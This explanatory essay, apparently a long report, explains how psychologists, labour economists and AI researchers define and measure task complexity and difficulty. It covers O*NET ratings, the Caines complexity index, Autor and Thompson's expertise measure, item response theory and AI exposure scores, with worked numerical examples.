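# Measuring the complexity of tasks for humans and for machines, and why the comparison is hard

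## What does it mean for a task to be complex or difficult?

A task's complexity is how many steps it has, how the steps depend on one another, and how much they change during the work. These are properties of the task itself, whereas its difficulty depends on who attempts it. Difficulty is how likely that person or machine is to fail, or how much effort the attempt takes.

Labour economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) most need the concepts of task complexity and difficulty. Labour economists study which tasks go to which workers and which go to machines, and how that division affects wages. AI researchers want to describe what a system can do, and one way is to state how hard a task it can complete. The two groups built their measures separately, and much of the vocabulary comes from psychology.

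### Tasks and skills

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing various tasks. Skills produce output only when workers apply them to tasks.

Older economic models did not distinguish between skills and tasks. They gave labour and machinery separate, fixed roles in production, which is adequate as long as workers with a given skill always perform the same tasks. At airports, gate agents' tasks changed while their skills stayed the same. Check-in machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers helped the remaining agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets.

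Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, describe a smartphone in the same way, as the product of many tasks, including design, making the chip and the battery, assembly, quality control, advertising and transport. Assembly can be done by craft workers, low-skill workers, robots, or people working with computerised equipment. Who does which task strongly affects pay. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016, if a group of US workers lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups.

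Autor's definition leaves out who does the work. Fernández-Macías and Bisello, in *Measuring the Content and Methods of Work*, point out that this is deliberate, because economists who study how machines replace people need a unit of work that either can perform. They also think the definition overlooks how employers shape tasks for social as well as technical reasons. Under Taylorism, a system of factory management that split craft work into standard, repetitive motions, managers made work routine partly to gain control over the people doing it. How repetitive a task is may therefore depend on how a firm organises the job, even when the product stays the same.

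Comparing people and machines is harder when they do different versions of a task under the same name. Autor, writing about the machines of 2013, notes that a firm has to codify a task before a relatively inflexible machine can take it over, whereas a worker can improvise when something unexpected happens. The machine may therefore receive a tidier task than the worker had.

### "More complex" in the economists' model

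Economists have their own use for the word "complex". Autor sets out a model, which he developed with Daron Acemoglu, that places all tasks on a line from 0 to 1. Workers have low, medium or high skill, and the productivity of each group at the task in position i is written α_L(i), α_M(i) or α_H(i). The model's one assumption about these productivities is that the ratios α_L(i)/α_M(i) and α_M(i)/α_H(i) both fall as i rises, so the more skilled group has a larger relative advantage at tasks further up the line.

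This example uses two of the groups and invented numbers. In an hour, a low-skill worker sorts 10 parcels and a high-skill worker sorts 12, a ratio of 0.83. In the same time, the low-skill worker drafts one usable clause of a contract and the high-skill worker drafts six, a ratio of 0.17. The lower ratio makes drafting the "more complex" task. If the low-skill worker earns $20 an hour and the high-skill worker earns $40, each sorted parcel costs $2.00 when the low-skill worker does it and $3.33 when the high-skill worker does. Each clause costs $20.00 and $6.67, respectively. The firm therefore gives the parcels to the low-skill worker and the clauses to the high-skill worker, although the high-skill worker is faster at both. Economists call this comparative advantage, where each task goes to whoever can do it at the lowest economic cost.

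In this model, a task is complex because skilled people are relatively better at it, not because it has more steps. The ordering of tasks by complexity therefore depends as much on the workers as on the tasks, and it need not hold for machines. When Autor adds machines to the model, he supposes that they become the cheapest option for a range of tasks in the middle of the ordering, because many of the routine tasks that firms can codify are there.

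A task is not necessarily hard for a machine just because a company employs people to do it. Nissan used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but far less in India. Robots could do much the same work in both countries, but Indian wages were about a tenth of Japanese wages.

### Why complexity and difficulty need separate names

Psychologists have wanted a usable definition of a task for decades. Hackman, in *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research*, complained that researchers knew little about tasks, even though differences between tasks clearly alter how people behave. Researchers can define a task in at least four ways: by the material that the performer has to process, the behaviour that a given standard of performance requires, what people typically do when they perform the task, or the abilities that it calls for. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the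 Wood for the Wrong Trees*, reject the last two as circular, because defining complex problem solving as whatever people do when they solve complex problems explains nothing.

Researchers in Beckmann and Goode's field study how people control small simulated systems. A participant changes some inputs on a screen, watches the outputs move, works out which input affects which output, and then tries to steer the outputs to target values. Beckmann and Goode separate variation in the results into three sources, which are the person, the task and the situation in which the person does the task. Complexity comes from the task and the situation, and it depends on how many pieces of information the participant has to process at the same time. They attribute difficulty to the person, and Beckmann defines it in a related paper as a person's quantifiable level of success in dealing with the demands of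 the task and situation.

Distinguishing complexity from difficulty is useful when one changes without the other. Suppose the simulation has a familiar story, with labels that the participant already understands. The participant can then rely on prior knowledge and skip the exploration that the experimenter meant to test. Scores improve, although the simulation's causal structure is just as complex as before. A researcher who used one word for both ideas would have to conclude that the system had become simpler.

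Researchers have often looked for the features of a system that go with poor scores and then called those features the source of its complexity. Beckmann and Goode object that complexity defined this way is just difficulty, since it is derived entirely from performance. They compared how 294 university students controlled four systems and found that neither the number of variables nor the number of relationships was a good indicator of complexity. The largest number of dependencies on any single output looked more promising. That fits their theory, because a person controlling an output has to keep everything that affects it in mind at once. But the evidence comes from four systems and one group of students, and Beckmann and Goode present the measure only as a candidate.

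Other researchers define complexity partly by what a person already knows. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, an article in an educational psychology journal, bases complexity on "element interactivity", which is how many pieces of information interact, given what the learner already holds in long-term memory. Someone learning to read has to combine the letters of a word one by one, while a fluent reader takes in the whole word, so on this view the same page is more complex for the beginner.

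Both camps agree that performance depends on the structure of the task and on the performer's knowledge, but they disagree about which of the two "complexity" should cover. There is a good reason to exclude knowledge when comparing people with machines. People and machines bring very different knowledge to a task, so a description of the task that includes one performer's knowledge cannot be a shared basis for comparing them.

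### Taking a task apart

Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, offers the best-known way to describe a task without reference to who performs it. He breaks every task into a product, the acts required to make it, and the information cues that guide those acts. From these he derives three dimensions of complexity. Component complexity grows with the number of distinct acts and cues. Coordinative complexity depends on how the acts relate to one another, especially the order in which they must be done. Dynamic complexity depends on how much the acts, the cues and the relations between them change during the work.

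When someone cooks pasta with tomato sauce, for example, the product is a hot plate of food. The task has seven distinct acts: boiling water, cooking the pasta, draining it, chopping an onion, frying it, simmering tomatoes with it, and combining the pasta with the sauce. At least four cues guide the cook: bubbles in the water, the firmness of the pasta, the colour of the onion and the thickness of the sauce. Chopping three onions instead of one takes longer but adds no new kind of act, so component complexity stays the same.

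Coordinative complexity concerns the order and timing of the acts. The cook has to boil the water before adding the pasta, cook the pasta before draining it, and drain it before combining everything. Chopping, frying and simmering also have to happen in that order before combining. These six links form two chains that meet at the last act, and the cook has to time the chains so that they finish together. Dynamic complexity is low in an ordinary kitchen but higher over a campfire, where the heat keeps changing and the right moment for each act changes with it.

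Campbell reviewed the same question in 1988 and identified four attributes that make a task complex: several possible paths to the goal, several outcomes to achieve at once, conflict between those outcomes, and uncertainty about whether a given path will lead to a given outcome. He derived a typology of complex tasks from these attributes. Campbell concentrates on the goals and the routes to them, whereas Wood concentrates on the work. For example, a cook who has to feed both a vegan and a committed meat-eater on a small budget must reconcile conflicting outcomes, but Wood's counts for the recipe would barely reflect this.

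Neither scheme gives a number that everyone must accept. "Boil the water" could be one act, or the same task could be four: fill the pan, set it on the hob, light the gas, wait. A recipe writer can assume that the reader knows how to fill a pan, but an engineer programming a robot arm can't, and may need dozens of acts for "Boil the water" alone. Counts of steps are comparable only if the same person, using the same rule, decides what a step is.

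### What researchers can observe

Researchers cannot observe difficulty directly, so they use quantities they can measure. Five common ones are the time a task takes, the share of attempts that fail, the training needed beforehand, the price a customer or employer pays, and, for machines, the amount of computation. Each is a reasonable sign of difficulty, but they may rank tasks differently.

Three tasks show this: multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper, folding a basket of laundry, and finding a fault in an unfamiliar computer program. The entries below are rough illustrations, not measurements. They assume a capable adult, or a professional programmer for the fault-finding task.

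| | Multiplication | Laundry | Program fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | about 10 minutes | about 20 minutes | 10 minutes to several days |
| Failures | common | very rare | common |
| Training | some years of school | a short demonstration | years of practice |
| Price | almost nothing | modest | high |
| Computation | one processor instruction | continuous processing of camera images | many passes of an AI model over the code |

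Multiplication is easier than laundry when difficulty is measured by time and price, but harder when it is measured by failures and training. People fail at multiplication because it takes many steps. The school method requires 64 single-digit products, so someone who gets each one right 99% of the time has about a 53% chance (0.99^64) of getting them all right, even before any mistakes in the addition. A computer's processor does the whole calculation in about a billionth of a second.

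The price in the table is low because calculators exist. Without them, an employer would pay for ten minutes of careful human work. Price therefore depends on the cheapest available performer, as it did at Nissan, and it can fall sharply and suddenly while the task remains equally complex.

Even a single measure, such as time, can rank two tasks in either order, depending on whether we use the median or the average. Suppose the programmer finds the fault in 10 minutes in six attempts out of ten and needs 300 minutes in the other four. Finding the fault is quicker than doing the laundry if we compare the median time of 10 minutes, but takes six times as long if we compare the average of 126 minutes. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose; a firm that pays by the hour, for example, cares about the average.

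### What the numbers permit

Numbers for difficulty come on different kinds of scale, and the kind determines which arithmetic makes sense.

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the gaps between them. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether second place was a second or an hour behind first. Ratings such as "easy", "medium" and "hard" are also ordinal, and writing them as 1, 2 and 3 doesn't make the gaps equal. Survey ratings of occupations, such as those in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, have the same problem, because a step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as a step from 5 to 6. The line of tasks in Autor's model is also an ordinal measure of complexity, because the assumption about skilled workers determines which of two tasks is more complex but not by how much.

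An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero only marks the freezing point of water.

Minutes, dollars and counts of errors are ratio scales, meaning they have equal steps and a true zero. We can therefore say that one task takes twice as long as another, but this does not imply that it is twice as difficult. Two baskets of laundry take twice as long to fold as one, but anyone who can fold the first can fold the second. The claim that minutes form any scale of difficulty needs separate evidence.

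### Inferring difficulty from success and failure

Item response theory takes a different route. It is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate how difficult the items on a test are, and how able the test-takers are, from the same table of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

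probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponential term is 1 and the probability is one half. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the term is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. When it is one unit below, the term is exp(1), or about 2.72, and the probability is 1/3.72, or 27%. The probability is 88% at two units above and 95% at three. The curve is steepest in the middle, so extra ability helps most on items the test-taker has an even chance of solving.

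The unit can be understood in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 73% chance is odds of about 2.7 to 1, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds by another 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. Difficulty in this model is therefore on an interval scale, so an item at 2 is not twice as difficult as an item at 1.

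Researchers estimate an item's difficulty by applying the formula in reverse. If test-takers of ability 0 solve an item 73% of the time, its difficulty is −1; if they solve it 27% of the time, its difficulty is +1. In practice the abilities are also unknown, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed successes and failures most probable. The estimated difficulty is called latent because researchers infer it from who succeeds and who fails and never observe it directly. Researchers use the same S-shaped curve to estimate the time horizon of an AI system, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

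All this depends on the strong assumption that one ordering of the items by difficulty holds for everyone who takes the test. The adult from the table multiplies correctly 53% of the time. If that person also succeeds in 99% of attempts at folding laundry, the model places multiplication about 4.5 units above laundry in difficulty. A pocket calculator gets every multiplication right but can't fold laundry at all. In the model, higher ability raises the chance of success on every item, so a calculator that does better than the adult at multiplication should also do better at folding. No choice of two difficulties and two abilities can reproduce both performers' results, even in versions of the model that give each item its own steepness, because higher ability still improves the odds on every item.

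## How do labour economists measure the complexity of work?

Labour economists need a figure for every occupation in a country, so they start from government databases that rate hundreds of occupations. They seldom use Wood's method of counting the acts and cues in a task. They treat work as complex when it demands a lot from the person doing it, so most of their measures describe what a human worker needs in order to do a job. These measures don't quite capture complexity as a property of the task, and they don't capture difficulty for a particular performer either.

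### How the US government rates occupations

The US Department of Labor published the first Dictionary of Occupational Titles in 1939 to help its employment service match job-seekers to vacancies. Later editions covered more than 12,000 job titles. Analysts from the department's field offices visited workplaces, watched and interviewed people, and rated what each job required in education, aptitudes and physical effort.

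The Dictionary's most concrete rating was specific vocational preparation, the time a typical worker needs to learn a job well enough for average performance. It has nine levels. At level 1 a short demonstration is enough, level 4 means three to six months, level 7 means two to four years, and level 9 means more than ten years. The levels are ordinal and cover very unequal spans of time, but researchers can convert them back into months or years, which they can't do with most other ratings of occupations.

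O*NET replaced the Dictionary. Its early releases recoded the Dictionary's ratings, and the first version built entirely on new data appeared in 2008. O*NET groups occupations by training time into five Job Zones, from those that need little or no preparation to those that need extensive preparation, such as law. Each zone corresponds to a range of the Dictionary's preparation levels.

Beyond training time, O*NET collects ratings of 239 characteristics, which it calls descriptors. About two-thirds of them are rated for both importance, from 1 to 5, and level, from 0 to 7. Level indicates how much of the skill or ability the work requires. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which is important to both lawyers and paralegals, although lawyers need it at a higher level. Example tasks mark points on the level scale. For speaking,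 greeting tourists is a 2, interviewing job applicants is a 4, and arguing a case before the Supreme Court is a 6.

The website converts all ratings to a scale from 0 to 100:

standardised score = (rating − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible) × 100

Lawyers score 70 for speaking, about 4.9 on the original scale, and paralegals score 54, about 3.8. Each descriptor has its own example tasks, so a 4 in speaking and a 4 in mathematics have no common reference point.

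Workers and trained analysts supply the ratings. Workers fill in postal questionnaires about their education and training, knowledge, activities and working conditions, and O*NET averages the answers for each occupation. Analysts rate abilities, because those questions proved too abstract for workers, and in 2008 they took over the skills ratings as well. They work from written information about the occupation, some of it from the workers' own answers, whereas the Dictionary's analysts visited workplaces.

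### Routine and non-routine tasks

The best-known use of these databases sorts tasks by whether a computer could follow instructions for them. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if people can write its steps down as explicit rules for a machine. They also separated manual from cognitive tasks, which gives four groups:

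| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | sorting, repetitive assembly | driving a truck, cleaning a building |
| Cognitive | keeping records, calculating | diagnosing a patient, legal writing |

A task is "routine" in this sense if programmers can write out the rules for doing it, whether or not it is frequent or dull. A bus driver may cover the same roads every day, but nobody in 2003 could write out the rules for handling traffic, because drivers know more than they can put into words (Polanyi's paradox). Which tasks count as routine depends on what programmers know how to specify at the time.

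The Dictionary had no rating for routineness, so Autor, Levy and Murnane used stand-ins. One was a rating of how far a job requires people to work to set limits, tolerances or standards. Later studies often combine such ratings into one number per occupation, using a formula from a 2013 paper by Autor and David Dorn:

routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Abstract tasks include problem-solving and managing. In an invented example, a clerk's job that scores 6 for routine, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract tasks has a routine task intensity of ln(6) − ln(1) − ln(2), or 1.10. A manager's job with scores of 3, 1 and 6 has an intensity of −0.69.

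These proxy measures rank some occupations oddly. Caines, Hoffmann and Kambourov (2017), in *Complex-Task Biased Technological Change and the Labor Market*, calculated routine intensity for US occupations and found accountants and auditors at the 96th percentile, financial managers at the 83rd and bus drivers at the 4th. They suggest that people in the accounting and finance jobs often follow set standards within strict hierarchies, which raises the routine score even though the work takes specialised knowledge and some abstract reasoning.

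Researchers now also use language models to sort tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, had a model assign each O*NET task description to one of six classes, which add interpersonal work to the original four. They then compared the results for occupations with an older set of scores. The two agreed fairly well for non-routine cognitive work, where the older scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the new ones, but hardly at all for non-routine manual work with other people (6%).

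### One index from 35 ratings

Caines and colleagues doubted that routineness was the main influence on pay and proposed complexity instead. They call a task complex if it involves higher-order skills, such as abstracting, solving problems, making decisions or communicating effectively. Beckmann and Goode object that it is circular to define tasks by the abilities they require. This objection matters less in economics, because economists want to explain wages, which depend partly on how scarce those abilities are.

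Caines and colleagues built their index from 35 O*NET abilities, skills and work activities that they judged to rise with complexity, including deductive reasoning, originality, critical thinking, programming and analysing data. They used the level ratings and ignored the importance ratings. Their published list has only 34 different names because "category flexibility", the ability to group things by different rules, appears twice.

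They then compressed the 35 ratings into one score with a statistical method called principal component analysis. The method is easiest to picture with two descriptors. Plot every occupation as a point, with its rating for deductive reasoning on one axis and its rating for critical thinking on the other. The points form a long, thin cloud, because occupations that need a lot of one usually need a lot of the other. The method finds the line through the cloud along which the points spread out most, and an occupation's position along that line is its score. With 35 descriptors nobody can draw the plot, but the score is still a weighted sum:

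score = (loading 1 × rating 1) + (loading 2 × rating 2) + … + (loading 35 × rating 35)

The loadings are the weights that preserve as much of the variation among occupations as possible. Caines and colleagues estimated them from 315 occupations, giving more weight to those that employed more people in 1980. Deductive reasoning has the largest loading, at 0.1870, and perceptual speed the smallest, at 0.0796. Of the 35 rows, 27 have loadings between 0.16 and 0.19, so the index is close to a plain average.

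Here is a small version for two occupations, with four of the real loadings and invented ratings:

| Descriptor | Loading | Laboratory technician | Sales manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive reasoning | 0.1870 | 3 | 4 |
| Complex problem solving | 0.1867 | 3 | 4 |
| Analysing data or information | 0.1807 | 6 | 4 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.0796 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | | 2.52 | 2.46 |

The technician's score is 3 × 0.1870 + 3 × 0.1867 + 6 × 0.1807 + 4 × 0.0796, or 2.52, so the technician's job ranks as slightly more complex. The 6 for analysing data almost offsets the lower ratings in reasoning and problem solving, and the extra point for perceptual speed puts the technician ahead. Perceptual speed has a small loading because occupations that need a lot of it don't reliably need a lot of the other abilities. A high loading means only that a descriptor rises and falls with the rest. It isn't directly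 related to how long the ability takes to learn or how much employers pay for it.

The last step turns the scores into percentiles. Professional, scientific, medical and senior management jobs fill most of the top tenth, and cleaning and machine-operating jobs fill much of the bottom tenth. Mechanics, technicians and craft workers are mostly in the middle.

### What the index shows about pay

Caines and colleagues compared US census data for 1980 with a similar survey for 2005, looking mainly at men. They called the top third of occupations complex and the rest simple. After inflation, average hourly wages rose by about 43% in complex occupations and about 12% in simple ones. The share of all hours worked in complex occupations also rose, from 34.6% to 40.5%.

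The comparison within simple occupations is more telling. Wages in routine and non-routine simple jobs grew by almost exactly the same amount, whereas routine jobs should have fallen behind if routineness drove wages. Workers who lose routine jobs can move into simple jobs that machines can't yet do, such as waiting tables, and Caines and colleagues argue that this competition holds down wages there too.

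The pattern held among workers of similar age, education and race. In 1980, people in the most complex occupations earned about 40% more than people in the least complex ones, and by 2005 they earned about twice as much. Routine intensity had no significant relationship with pay once the comparison accounted for complexity. Employment tended to grow faster in complex occupations, but the difference was not statistically significant in comparisons between whole occupations.

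Caines and colleagues apply ratings from a 2015 release of O*NET to jobs as they were in 1980. If some well-paid occupations became more demanding in between, the ratings would fit the wages of 2005 better than those of 1980, and the reward for complexity would seem to grow faster than it did. Caines and colleagues report similar results with the older Dictionary, so the mismatch in dates is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

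Another weakness is the choice of descriptors. Chiu, Mylonas and Zaporzan (2021), in *Summary of Memo on (Task) Complexity Measurement*, found no justification for using 35 descriptors instead of, say, 30. When they kept only the 30, 20 or 10 with the highest loadings, the ranking of occupations changed. Other ways of measuring complexity gave similar results at the top and bottom of the ranking but different results in the middle. So the index can distinguish a surgeon's job from a cleaner's, but small differences between occupations in the middle mean little.

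Chiu and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum can't separate depth from breadth. Suppose all the loadings are equal, one job needs level 5 in 20 of the 35 descriptors and nothing in the rest, and a second job needs level 3 in all 35. The second job scores higher, 105 to 100, but whether it is more complex depends on how we define complexity.

### Expertise, and what happens when tasks disappear

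The Caines index gives each occupation one fixed score, so it can't show what happens when a machine takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the rest. Autor and Neil Thompson work on this problem in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), starting from two jobs that both involve keeping traffic from colliding. The median US crossing guard earned $36,370 a year, and the median air traffic controller earned $137,380. Most adults could work as a crossing guard almost immediately, but few could work as an air traffic controller without long training.

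*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) turns this contrast into a model. The model treats expertise as a worker's capability to perform specific tasks, and ranks tasks and workers on one scale. A worker can do every task at or below their own level and none above it, which is a strict version of the single ordering that the Rasch model requires. The model's other main assumption is that jobs are bundles of tasks, so a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines haven't taken over.

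Suppose a job has three tasks, which need expertise of 20, 50 and 80, and workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only the top fifth of workers can do the job. Automating one task can lower or raise the wage, depending on which task it is. If a machine takes over the hardest task, anyone above 50 qualifies, which is half the workforce, so more people enter and the wage falls. If a machine takes over the easiest task, still only a fifth of workers qualify, but they spend all their time on the harder tasks and produce more, so the wage rises.

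Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed after 1980. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. A count of routine tasks would have led us to expect similar results for both.

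### Measuring expertise from words

To test the model on other occupations, Autor and Thompson rated the expertise of thousands of tasks from the words in their descriptions, without judging what the tasks involve. Specialists coin words for things that they discuss often and other people rarely mention, so a task description that contains specialist words probably describes specialist work. An expert word is one that is rare and appears mainly in one field. "Elasticity" qualifies because a reader can guess from it that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine, journalism and elsewhere, so it doesn't indicate any particular expertise.

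The word statistics come from a guide based on 60,000 samples of American educational reading. The guide's index is logarithmic, with 10 points for each tenfold difference in frequency. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Subtracting the index from 100 makes higher numbers mean more expertise. A task's score is the average over the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. The final scale sets the average for 1980 at 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations spread around that average, at 1.

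The method makes mistakes. "Mop" is rare in print, so the method would count it as an expert word, and Autor and Thompson correct such cases with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. The scores for managers are harder to correct. Their task descriptions are full of phrases like "improve efficiency", which score low, and among managers higher measured expertise goes with slightly lower pay. Across all occupations, though, the measure predicts wages well. One standard deviation more expertise went with about 18% higher pay in 1980 and about 36% in 2018, and part of this pay difference remained among occupations whose workers had similar education.

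Labour economists compared the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with the 2018 O*NET to find which tasks had disappeared, using a language model to match descriptions with the same meaning but different wording. For file clerks, about 13.2% of the 1977 tasks had no match in 2018, including operating a keypunch to put data on cards. The occupation's average expertise was 0.22, and the average for the lost tasks was −1.55. Losing them raised the occupation's average by an estimated 0.23, which is the share lost multiplied by the gap, 0.132 × (0.22 + 1.55). New tasks, such as typing file numbers into a computer, made up 5.3% of the 2018 list. They scored far below the rest and lowered the average by 0.28, so file clerks' measured expertise barely changed.

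Autor and Thompson applied this measure of expertise to 303 occupations. A rise in expertise of 0.1 standard deviations was associated with about 1.8% higher wages and 5% lower employment, while occupations that gained tasks tended to gain in both wages and employment. The number of tasks a job has lost therefore explains only part of the change in its wages.

These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the wages. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. It would have risen in 173 occupations and fallen in 127. Relative wages then rose in the first group and fell in the second, which supports the model and may explain why automation of routine work did not lower wages in all routine jobs. The employment effects had the expected sign but were not statistically significant.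 Autor and Thompson also accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

Much of the 1977 Dictionary repeated earlier editions, so some tasks that seem to disappear after 1977 may already have been gone by then. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the same reasoning to AI and argue that one technology can raise the barriers to some occupations while opening others to less expert workers. This is a prediction from the model, and their evidence for it comes from earlier waves of automation.

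### Problems with the ratings

Analysts now rate the abilities and skills in O*NET from written descriptions. These make up 26 of the 35 rows in the index by Caines and colleagues, so self-rating by workers can distort only the other nine. Economists who use O*NET still often describe it as a survey in which workers rate their own jobs, and Caines and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring it to the Dictionary.

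Self-ratings may also be skewed by who answers the questionnaires. By one estimate, 70% of the employers that O*NET approached agreed to hand them out, and 65% of their workers sent them back, so fewer than half of the intended workers answered. The questionnaires are long and wordy, which probably discourages people who read less easily. If those people also have the less demanding jobs within an occupation, the occupation's average ratings will be too high. O*NET does not publish the characteristics of the people who answered, so outsiders can't check whether this happens.

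Averaging ratings is a problem no matter who gives them. O*NET averages its ordinal levels across people, and the Caines index then adds them across descriptors, as if all the steps between levels were equal. In the small index above, suppose the step from 5 to 6 in analysing data is only half as large as the others, so that a 6 should count as 5.5. The technician's score then drops from 2.52 to 2.43, and the sales manager's job becomes the more complex one, even though the order of the ratings is the same. With 35 descriptors a single step matters less, but it could still reverse the order of occupations with similar scores.

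The top of the scale also goes largely unused. Chiu and colleagues report that workers don't give themselves scores above 6, and attribute this to the extreme examples at that end. For speaking, arguing before the Supreme Court is a 6, so the average lawyer, who never does it, gets 4.9. The index therefore understates the differences between very demanding occupations.

A review by the National Academies found that analysts were still using largely the same ability scales as in O*NET's prototype, and that these scales caused problems for users of the data. O*NET's *Supporting Statement B* describes clearer instructions and a clearer layout for the example tasks, but only in the knowledge and work activities questionnaires, which workers fill in.

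One score per occupation also hides differences between jobs with the same title. O*NET treats disagreement between workers in an occupation as measurement error, although two secretaries may disagree because they do different work. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) describes the aim as helping people tell occupations apart, not necessarily capturing every subtle difference between jobs in different industries. The ratings also differ in age, because O*NET updates them in batches. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists one release with new ratings for 100 occupations, for example. A researcher who compares two releases may therefore find no change in an occupation because nobody has surveyed it again.

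### How much time does each task take?

Expertise scores and many other measures give every task in an occupation the same weight. A better average would weight each task by the time workers spend on it, but O*NET doesn't collect that. Workers report only whether they do a task and, if so, how often, on a seven-point scale from once a year or less to hourly or more.

Bouquet and Sheffi use these answers to estimate each task's share of an occupation's work. They convert each answer to a number of times per year, such as 1 for yearly or less, 104 for more than weekly, 260 for daily and 2,080 for hourly or more. Suppose 80% of the workers in an occupation do a task, half of them daily and half more than weekly. The average worker does it 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104) times a year, or about 146 times. Dividing this by the total for all the occupation's tasks gives the task's share.

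By this estimate, work is quite concentrated in a few tasks. The median occupation has 19 tasks, and on average the top three account for about 31% of the work. Pay tends to be about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in concentration. The weights also affect exposure scores, the estimates of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up.

Counting how often tasks occur measures the time spent on them only if every task takes equally long, which Bouquet and Sheffi have to assume. For an accountant whose only tasks are answering a client's question every hour and preparing the annual accounts once a year, their method gives the accounts 1 part in 2,081, or about 0.05% of the job. But if each answer takes five minutes and the accounts take 240 hours, the accounts take up 58% of the working time. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little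 weight to rare, long tasks, and they test it with other assumptions about duration. Long tasks that need sustained thought may well be among the most complex parts of a job, so the error could matter most when measuring complexity.

Weighting tasks equally has the same weakness. File clerks lost 13.2% of the tasks on their list, but the job changed far more than that figure implies if those tasks took up half their day, and hardly changed if they took an hour a month.

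## How do economists estimate which tasks machines can do?

O*NET's ratings describe what a job demands of a person, but a job that demands a lot of a person may demand little of a machine. Economists therefore calculate exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job machines could take over or speed up. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* distinguishes exposure from usage, which is how much people in an occupation already use AI. Exposure is a judgement about what is possible, so it depends heavily on who makes the judgement and what they look at.

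### One task, four scores

Four well-known measures show how much the method matters. The test case is a task that heating mechanics do, "diagnose and repair heating systems".

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne scored whole occupations in *The Future of Employment*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each occupation as automatable or not with the best computer-controlled equipment of the day. Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET ratings for things that computers did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical model to predict the marks from these ratings, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and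 these made up 47% of US employment. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk, according to a chart that Autor and Thompson reproduce in a 2026 lecture.

This method does not score the heating task separately. It assigns one probability to the mechanic's whole occupation, which covers finding a fault, replacing a valve and writing the invoice.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), Michael Webb compared the wording of tasks with the wording of patents. He extracted verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents and from O*NET's task descriptions, then scored each task by how common its pairs were among the patents. The heating task yields "diagnose system" and "repair system". If 12 of every 10,000 pairs in AI patents concerned diagnosing systems and one concerned repairing them, the task would score the average, 6.5 per 10,000, with nearly all of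 that from diagnosis. Patents show where inventors expect to make money, which is useful evidence about the next few years, but an inventor can patent a method that never works well enough to sell. The wording can also mislead, because a patent for diagnosing faults in a computer network could raise a heating mechanic's score.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans left out tasks altogether and worked with human abilities. They took ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation and reading comprehension, and asked people in an online survey whether each one was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. An ability's exposure is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's exposure is an average over abilities, with more weight on the abilities that the occupation needs most:

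exposure of occupation = sum of (exposure of ability × level × importance) / sum of (level × importance)

This example uses two abilities and invented numbers. Problem sensitivity, which is noticing that something is wrong, has an exposure of 6, and manual dexterity has an exposure of 1. A heating mechanic needs problem sensitivity at level 4 with importance 3, and dexterity at level 4 with importance 4. Multiplying level by importance gives weights of 12 and 16, so the mechanic's exposure is (12 × 6 + 16 × 1) / 28, or 3.1. An auditor with weights of 16 and 2 scores 5.4. A high score means that AI applications draw on the same abilities as the job, but they may still be unable to do it.

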